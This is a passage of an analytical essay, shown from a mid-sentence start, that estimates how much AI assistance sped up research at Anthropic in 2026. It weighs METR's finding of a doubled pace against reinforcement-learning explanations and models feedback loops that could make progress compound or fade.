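| Other work also becomes 1.5 times as fast | √(8 × 1.5) | 3.5 |

It is also unclear whose work has sped up. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and many of them build products. If the increase is mostly in product code, research has sped up less. The eightfold increase is also an average, so a minority of people who run many agents could account for much of it. In an extreme case, a tenth of the contributors could merge 71 times as much code as before and the rest the same amount. Applying the square root to each person's increase separately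 would then give an average uplift of 1.7.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The figure would fall much below 2 only if several kinds of error were large or one were very large, though all of them seem likely to exist to some degree. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time, or by having a model remove useless lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

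### What the models can do in research

An uplift of 4 would require AI to speed up more than coding. Even if all of Anthropic's extra code is useful, other work would have to go twice as fast. If the same work now takes 1.83 times as much code as it used to, other work would have to go 3.7 times as fast. Recent tests of research skills make this hard to believe.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR extended their tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But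 they are improving at such work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

Other evaluations found a similar split. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its strong performance on one task, training a small language model quickly, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reached the same conclusion from early results on a new Epoch AI test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

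Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that benchmarks overstate models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time inside each company with the length extrapolated from METR's benchmark. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

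None of these tests directly measures how much faster AI makes researchers. A model may still save a researcher hours by drafting several weak evaluations even if it can't design a good one by itself, and excelling at a benchmark saves little time if researchers rarely do that task. But the results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up coding and other checkable work, and speeding up the rest of research only a little.

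### A range for 2026

The evidence suggests that AI tools made researchers at a leading laboratory roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast in mid-2026, most likely a little more than twice as fast. Applying Rush's discounts to Anthropic's code gives the lower end. Taking nearly all of that code at face value gives the upper end, as does correcting the staff poll for the kind of overconfidence seen in 2025. With compute for experiments held fixed, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that software progress would be about 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. Programmers and technical workers elsewhere probably gained less, since both the late-2025 trial and METR's survey gave lower figures.

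The uplift is probably higher by late 2026, because better models have come out since and METR's pilot found a large gain from one such improvement in models. An uplift of 3 or even 4 is possible at the companies that use agents most heavily. But Hua's study found no reliable gain in merged work from better models, so review and other manual steps could be holding up most of the increase. The doubling that METR found in Anthropic's overall pace of progress doesn't resolve this, since it may have causes other than faster researchers.

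## Is AI assistance or reinforcement learning behind the faster progress of 2026?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is the best evidence on this question, but outsiders can check only part of it. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR's access to the models themselves was restricted, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Donations fund METR, and it took no payment for the work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown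 calls* (2026), but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

### What METR measured

Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
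|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range in the third row comes from choices such as which models to include and how to draw the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test one such choice. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored far above the earlier Opus models, and it may belong to a larger class of model. If the trend line can jump at that release, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one instead of 1.9 times. This matters for forecasts because a company benefits from moving to a larger class of model only once, while a steeper slope may continue.

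A one-time jump was a reasonable explanation in the spring, but it no longer fits the data by itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought at the time that Mythos was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz points out that one can still argue for a single jump using only the public models, but the newer internal models lie too high for that. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

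The index has other limits. It covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely scores track broader usefulness. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated. The figure for all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

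### Where the 80 percent comes from

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, an 80 percent share would mean that it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The word "current" matters because METR thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic made a similar point about Mythos Preview in April, attributing the gains it could identify to human research. METR also found that AI can't yet produce major advances in the core work of training models without people, although researchers reported "signs of life". The 80 percent therefore refers mainly to people working faster with AI.

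Anthropic's researchers did not all agree on the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

The other redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since a list of what made models better would be useful to any competitor, but outsiders would need the same list to judge whether AI assistance or RL was the cause. Readers can therefore see that the index rose faster, but they have to trust METR about why.

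That trust has some basis. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access. A planned check of how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety never happened, because Anthropic withdrew it midway.

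Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two estimates are not independent, since METR relied on Anthropic's data.

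### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates that AI would have to speed researchers up about tenfold. The calculation has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption that can be checked.

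**Software's share of progress.** Since AI assistance speeds up only software's share of progress, s, doubling the total requires a software speedup of:

x = 1 + 1/s

With Greenblatt's share of two-thirds, x is 2.5, and with the 44 percent from the earlier growth rates, it is 3.3. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

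Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence that software's share is large. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, although the largest training runs had passed that size by early 2025. Public estimates of the Claude models' training compute have usually been too high. If software supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's progress, x would be only 2.25.

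**Labour's share of research effort.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the required uplift is the square of the software speedup, or roughly 4 to 9. The required uplift is more sensitive to this assumption than to the other. For a software speedup of 2.5, it is 5.3 with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and 15.6 with an exponent of one-third. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, or around 40, which would imply an exponent of only about 0.25.

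**Harder discoveries.** Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year but has grown 2.5 times as fast for the past four months. It is then 1.7 times as high as it would have been. If one percent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by two percent, making up for the harder discoveries takes √1.7, or 1.3, times the effort. Total research effort then has to be 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.3 times what it would otherwise have been. With an exponent of 0.55, that means an uplift of 8.7, close to Cotra's 10.

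But after a full year at that pace, the same calculation gives an uplift of 24, or more than 100 if one percent more effort raises efficiency by only one percent. No one at Anthropic reports an uplift close to either figure. The year-long acceleration therefore can't have come from faster researchers alone, unless good ideas are running out much more slowly than this model assumes. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

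Cotra supports the figure of 10 with informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Such reports have been too high before, and the evidence from trials, surveys and code suggested an uplift of 1.5 to 3 for mid-2026, with 3 or 4 possible by the end of the year. An uplift of 3 would make overall progress about 1.55 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 about 1.75 times. Either would explain much of the doubling but not all of it, and would explain less once discoveries get harder.

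The calculation also assumes that a doubled slope on the AECI means effective compute is growing twice as fast. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than the public one. If Anthropic has focused its training on such tasks, the index could rise twice as fast even though the growth of effective compute less than doubled, and the necessary uplift would be smaller.

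### Did experiment compute grow too?

Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. When researchers get more done, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company that can buy compute at a constant price does best to increase it by the same factor as the uplift, U. With Greenblatt's exponents, research effort then rises by:

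U^0.55 × U^0.45 = U

On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from AI labour and 45 percent from the added compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about the argument, gives the result as 44 percent from AI, 36 percent from research compute and 20 percent unexplained.

METR's finding on training compute does not contradict this, since experiments use a different part of the budget. Some of the interviews support it. One researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

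The table shows how much the added compute changes the necessary uplift. It uses the same assumptions as before: a software speedup of 2.5, an exponent of 0.55 for labour, and a two percent rise in efficiency for each percent of research effort.

| Time at the faster pace | Research effort needed | Uplift if experiment compute stays on its old trend | Uplift if experiment compute rises by the same factor |
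|---|---|---|---|
| Just begun | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 3.3 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 5.7 | 24 | 5.7 |

The figures in the last column are much closer to what people have measured. But Anthropic would have had to run several times more experiments than its old trend implied, on top of compute growth that was already fast. It has not published data showing whether it did.

The price of compute probably did not stay constant, either. To get more chips for research, a company must buy them or divert them from training models and serving customers, and both options get more expensive the more chips it takes. If every doubling of research compute made the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would add less compute, and AI's share of the combined gain would rise from 55 to 80 percent. Tadepalli doubts that the price rises that steeply.

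It is also unclear whether METR's 80 percent includes the added compute. If METR counted the compute among the other factors, there is no compute share to separate from the 80 percent. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI still caused the purchase. Tadepalli's argument is most useful for estimating how fast researchers are working. It also means that a chip shortage could end part of the acceleration even while the models keep improving.

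### Reinforcement learning, a year late

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the acceleration. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the ECI's acceleration in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, came from OpenAI, whose models led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and this change is visible on the ordinary ECI, without internal data.

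Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024. Each of the two companies has doubled its pace only once. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before reasoning models. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the second acceleration shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reasoning RL, which reached Anthropic a year later.

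METR's lower figure for all developers, a 1.4-times increase, fits this explanation. Suppose OpenAI's pace started at 1 and Anthropic's at 1.2, since nostalgebraist puts Anthropic's earlier pace a bit higher, and each then doubled, to 2 and 2.4. When Anthropic takes the lead from OpenAI, the frontier's pace rises from 2 to 2.4, or 1.2 times. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it may include some months from before OpenAI's pace doubled. If six of the baseline's nineteen months came before then, the average earlier pace is 1.7 and the increase is 1.4 times. Two companies that each doubled their pace once could therefore have produced METR's figure without help from AI.

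METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can expand RL by taking compute from pretraining. If RL rises from 5 to 50 percent of a fixed training budget, RL compute grows tenfold. METR saw separate figures for pretraining and RL, so it may have had good reasons to reject this explanation, but the published version doesn't contain them.

The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the explanation requires that the company waited until late that year to do RL on a large scale. The first break also doesn't look like a short-lived gain. nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's progress since then as roughly steady, while the low-base argument implies that RL compute could grow exceptionally fast for only about a year. Either RL keeps improving models for longer than that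 argument suggests, or something else sustained progress as RL's gains shrank.

OpenAI uses coding agents heavily, so if AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have produced a second acceleration at OpenAI too. nostalgebraist doesn't see one, which counts against the AI assistance explanation. This could still fit METR's account if OpenAI's gains from RL have been falling and AI assistance has made up for them. The flattening scenario would then already be under way at OpenAI, hidden by a steady overall trend. This is speculative, but some evidence from pretraining points in the same direction.

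### What pretraining shows

Since RL leaves pretraining loss unchanged, a faster fall in this loss must come from larger pretraining runs or better pretraining methods.

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in the curve over the past year or so.

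So something other than RL has sped up at OpenAI. If the overall trend stayed the same, progress from the stages after pretraining must have slowed. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI has not yet released the models that benefit most from the better pretraining. The curve doesn't show whether AI assistance, more compute or new human ideas caused the improvement.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but the two can't be compared directly because each company tests on its own code. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated is consistent with either AI assistance or RL, since better RL methods are algorithmic progress too. It is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply trained much larger models. If Anthropic's training runs really are this small, the company may still be able to expand RL by making them larger, which would delay the point at which its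 budget limits RL but leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of the progress in open models, whose weights anyone can download, comes after pretraining. Among open models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. So about half of open models' progress came from RL, other later training and longer thinking. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the closed models of the leading companies. If it does, doubling Anthropic's overall pace through later training alone would be hard, because that half of progress would have to triple its speed while pretraining improved at its old rate.

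### Which data would settle it

Anthropic already has most of the figures needed to tell these explanations apart, and METR has seen some of them. The most useful would be:

- **Compute for pretraining and RL, model by model.** If Anthropic greatly increased RL's share in late 2025, just before its trend broke upwards, nostalgebraist is probably right about much of the acceleration. If the share had been high since early 2025, the explanation fails.
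- **Capability at equal pretraining loss.** Kaplan has both the loss and the index scores for Anthropic's models. If models with the same loss improved no faster in 2026 than before, later training can't have caused the acceleration. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because AI also helps people to do research on RL.
- **Total compute for experiments.** In Anthropic's September measurements, the company reported how it allocates compute and how much of its research AI leads. Repeating them every few months would show whether experiments have grown as quickly as Tadepalli expects.
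- **The date of each company's acceleration.** If AI assistance is the cause, companies should speed up when they get strong agents. If RL is the cause, they should speed up when they expand RL, however good their agents are.

Until such figures are public, the most likely explanation is a mix of causes. Judging by measured uplifts, faster researchers could plausibly account for half or more of the acceleration. Additional experiments and a late gain from RL could account for the rest. METR's 80 percent is possible, particularly for the most recent months, but it requires either a very high uplift or a large increase in experiment compute.

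### If returns to RL flatten

The explanations lead to quite different forecasts for Anthropic. In the table, flattening removes only the part of the acceleration that is not due to AI assistance or research compute. The current trend is 29 AECI points a year, up from about 15.

| Main cause of the acceleration | Points a year after flattening |
|---|---|
| AI assistance, 80 percent | 26 |
| AI assistance, 44 percent, and research compute, 36 percent | 26, or 21 if research compute returns to its old trend |
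| A late gain from RL | 15 |

The first two rows are optimistic because they assume that AI assistance is as useful after RL flattens as it was before. AI has sped up RL researchers, among others. If a third of the gain from AI assistance came through their work and disappeared when RL flattened, the 26 in the first row would fall to about 22. The last row could also be too high, since RL probably contributed something to Anthropic's progress before late 2025.

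The order in which companies slow down would also help distinguish the two explanations. If RL caused both accelerations, OpenAI should slow first, because its gain began a year earlier. If AI assistance is the main cause, the companies with the best internal agents should keep their pace the longest. By October, Anthropic's index showed no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast.

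Detecting a slowdown, and so telling the forecasts apart, would probably take at least half a year of new models. The difference between 26 and 15 points a year is less than 3 points a quarter, and METR's graph already shows gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same pretrained model.

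## Does a modest speedup compound or fade?

The forecast of 26 points per year after gains flatten assumes that AI assistance will speed up progress next year as much as it does now. But researchers who work twice as fast also use up the easy ideas sooner. If their tools never improved, most of the speedup would be gone within a year. If the tools improve, whether the speedup compounds or fades depends on how much more research each improvement makes possible.

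### Ideas get harder to find

Productivity in the United States grows more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, even though research has expanded. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) reports that the White House science office seems to blame problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think new discoveries have become harder to make. AI research has the same difficulty. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement a laboratory can make only once.

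In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this effect, and many recent models of AI research build on it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast, and below 1 some of the effort goes into duplicating other people's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

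growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If β is above 0, the same research effort produces slower growth as efficiency rises. With λ and β both equal to 1, a fixed team adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, it reaches 3 in the second and 4 in the third, so annual growth falls from 100 percent to 50 and then to 33. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the laboratory has to double its research effort every year.

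λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. This ratio, λ/β, is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and that staff and chips roughly triple too, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

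### What a one-time doubling is worth

Suppose a laboratory gets an AI tool that doubles its research effort at once and never improves. More people and chips still triple research effort each year, as before, and λ and β are both 1. Without the tool, efficiency after t years is 3^t. With it, every year's additions are twice as large:

A = 1 + 2 × (3^t − 1) = 2 × 3^t − 1

| Years with the tool | Efficiency without it | Efficiency with it | Speed of software progress, compared with no tool | Lead in months |
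|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.06 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.02 | 7.4 |

Progress is twice as fast at first but only 1.2 times as fast after a year, and it eventually returns to the old pace. The laboratory keeps its gains. Its efficiency approaches twice what it would otherwise have been, a permanent lead of about seven and a half months.

The lead equals the time research effort would have taken to double without the tool (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years), so it is the same for any λ and β. With a higher return, the extra effort produces a larger efficiency gain, but efficiency also grows faster without the tool, so the lead stays the same. λ does affect how quickly the lead builds up. At λ = 0.5, progress is 1.41 times as fast as without the tool at first, 1.20 times after one year and 1.11 times after two.

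With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a researcher uplift of 2 would give a lasting lead of about four months, and an uplift of 4 about eight. That lead is worth having, but it can't make up for a slowdown in reasoning RL that lowers the pace year after year. AI's contribution to research has to keep growing to offset such a slowdown.

### Adding the feedback

AI tools do improve, partly because of the research they help with. More efficient training produces a better model, and the better model adds to research effort, which raises efficiency again. The strength of this loop is the product of its three links:

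loop gain = (return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last link from how ECI scores rise with training compute. A one percent rise in compute adds about 0.065 points, so a tripling adds about 7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which gives the link a value of 6.5. With a return to research of 1, the loop gain exceeds 1 if one ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

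The growth equation shows why progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the loop gain, (λ/β) × φ, is greater than 1. If research effort rises in proportion to A^φ while human labour and compute stay fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λφ−β). This rate rises with A only if λφ is greater than β, which is the same as a loop gain greater than 1. At exactly 1 the growth rate is constant, and below 1 it gradually falls.

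Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Even if a machine were better than people at every intellectual task, ideas could run out faster than the machines improve. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in response to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In principle, the loop gain can also exceed 1 while people still do some of the work.

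### How strong is the loop now?

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, its models had gained 16 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no net help at the start of this period and that it had made them 4 times as productive by 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is:

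ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

The loop gain is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well below 1. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop gain to reach 1, Anthropic's research effort would have had to rise by 15 percent when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

Anthropic itself expects the true uplift to be lower than 4, and that figure measures only people's output. If experiment compute is fixed and we use Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or less than 5 percent per point, and the loop gain falls to 0.31. If the uplift in mid-2026 was between 1.5 and 3, as the trials, surveys and code records suggest, the loop gain was only 0.09 to 0.25.

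The data are also mismatched, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview but the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher on the ECI, the same uplift is spread over more points, so each point accounts for less of it.

The estimate could also be too low, mainly because 9 percent is an average, while acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If research effort had stayed flat for the first 8 points and then quadrupled over the last 8, each recent point would have added 17 percent, enough to pass the threshold.

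The tenfold uplift that Cotra inferred for autumn 2026 gives another test. If uplift rose from 2.2 in mid-2026 to 10 while Anthropic's models gained 8 ECI points, research effort rose by about 10 percent per point, which is below the threshold. If the models gained only 5 points during the same rise in uplift, research effort rose by 17 percent per point. The design of METR's pilot comparing two Claude models is suitable for measuring this, but the pilot covered only one task.

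The return to research is also uncertain. The highest published estimate of software progress is tenfold a year, which would make the return ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point.

| Research effort over the 16 points | Loop gain at a return of 1 | Loop gain at a return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1.25-fold (uplift of 1.5) | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Up 1.8-fold (uplift of 3) | 0.25 | 0.51 |
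| Up 2.1-fold (uplift of 4) | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Up 4-fold (the paper's assumption) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold, and the high return may result from bad measurement. The method divides one growth rate by another and assumes that both have been steady, but AI labour has recently grown very fast at some companies. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, the true return is lower than estimated.

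The last link may also be weaker than 6.5 when compute is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, faster research would stop improving the models, and the loop would stop. But they also see a way the loop could continue. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

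AI can also reduce the compute it needs to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. This second feedback loop could push the total above 1 even if the first fell short, but it looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but progress roughly levelled off once they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors ran out of ideas much more slowly, with each further percent of improvement costing about $2,500. If agents soon exhaust the improvements they can find, running more of them adds little.

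### Below the threshold

Feedback can still be useful when the loop gain is below 1. Suppose a new method makes training 10 percent more efficient. At a loop gain of 0.56, the better model eventually adds a further 5.5 percent, that gain adds about 3 percent more, and so on. The total approaches 24 percent.

The same happens when people and compute keep growing. Let g₀ be the growth of effective compute that these outside inputs would produce by themselves, measured in logarithms, and let G be the loop gain. Feedback adds G times whatever the total growth is, so:

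g = g₀ + G × g, which gives g = g₀ / (1 − G)

This multiplier follows from Cunningham and colleagues' parameters, though they don't calculate it. If research effort quadrupled over the 16 points, G is 0.56 and progress eventually becomes 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. If research effort only doubled, G is 0.28 and progress becomes 1.4 times as fast. Unlike the gain from a tool that never improves, this speedup lasts as long as the outside inputs keep growing.

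The feedback takes time to build up. The table shows overall progress when training compute grows fourfold a year and outside inputs triple research effort each year. It assumes that λ and β are both 1 and that the feedback starts at zero.

| Time since feedback began | Overall speedup if research effort doubles per 16 points | Overall speedup if it quadruples per 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
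| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 2 years | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| Long run | 1.39 | 2.29 |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic. Without feedback, effective compute in this example grows 12-fold a year. If its logarithm grew 2.29 times as fast, effective compute would grow almost 300-fold a year. Even the highest estimates of recent growth, fivefold for training compute and tenfold for software, combine to give only 50-fold growth a year.

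In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the forecasters. The loop gain would have to reach two-thirds for feedback alone to produce that acceleration while staying below the threshold.

The multiplier assumes that each ECI point keeps adding the same percentage to research effort, which would fail if AI got steadily better at coding while people still made all the difficult choices. It also assumes that larger training runs and better algorithms improve AI researchers equally, and that improvements feed back at once. In reality, a laboratory has to train a new model, test it and give it to its staff before the model can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length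 of this cycle the generation time, and shows that progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. For a modest speedup, a long generation time mainly makes the amplification arrive later than the table shows.

Feedback also amplifies losses. If outside growth fell by a quarter, total growth would eventually fall by a quarter, as long as the loop gain stayed the same. A slowdown in reasoning RL would therefore reduce growth by more than its direct effect on the models, because the models would also get better at AI research more slowly.

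If the number of people and chips stopped growing, progress would slow with or without feedback, but it would slow less quickly with feedback. If efficiency were initially tripling every year and the return were 1, its growth rate would halve in 11 months without feedback and in about two years with a loop gain of 0.56.

The outside inputs depend partly on AI progress itself, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop adds to the software loop and could push the total over the threshold, though they expect it to work more slowly. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but much of their spending is funded by investors who expect future returns. The chips also need data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

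### Tadepalli's two conditions

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI capability as a single quantity. Tadepalli divides it into the share of research tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, and the amount of research a chip can supply on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

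If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do soon limit the speedup. Greater capability raises that limit by letting AI do more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains, the same chips are spread over more work.

Tadepalli compares the growth of each with the growth of research labour, g_R. In the formulas, g_ν is the yearly growth in efficiency and g_h is the growth in the length of task that models can complete, both measured in logarithms. Software contributes a share s of g_h, k converts longer tasks into a larger automated share, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

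efficiency return = g_ν / g_R = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The second return is 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Both returns are above 1, so his central estimates imply that progress would eventually accelerate by itself. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the next doubling requires. It also cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of 2.5, which makes the limit that human labor places on research 11 times as high.

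These inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates by itself | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent isn't a forecast. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and warns that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. No simulation accelerated in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85 percent did in the fifth with the fastest.

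The central estimate of the efficiency return, 1.07, is fragile. It combines four measurements of efficiency growth, with half the weight on falling prices for running openly available models. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, 0.09, is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for improvements that help equally at every scale. Without it, the return would be about 1.26. If only that estimate were correct, the return would be 0.1 and acceleration would be impossible.

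How experiment compute is counted matters just as much. Tadepalli's baseline counts only labour as research input. If experiment compute counts too, total inputs have grown at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the central estimate of the efficiency return drops to 0.8. For a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, that estimate suggests a speedup wouldn't sustain itself, although the capability return, at 2.6, would still be high enough to sustain one.

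Tadepalli's central values imply acceleration, whereas Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak for that. The results differ mainly because Tadepalli's conditions describe what happens eventually if recent trends continue, not what is happening now. If AI and human labour are equal and AI can do at least half the tasks, one percent more efficiency raises total labour by only half a percent in the model. The loop gain today is then about 0.54, half the efficiency return of 1.07.

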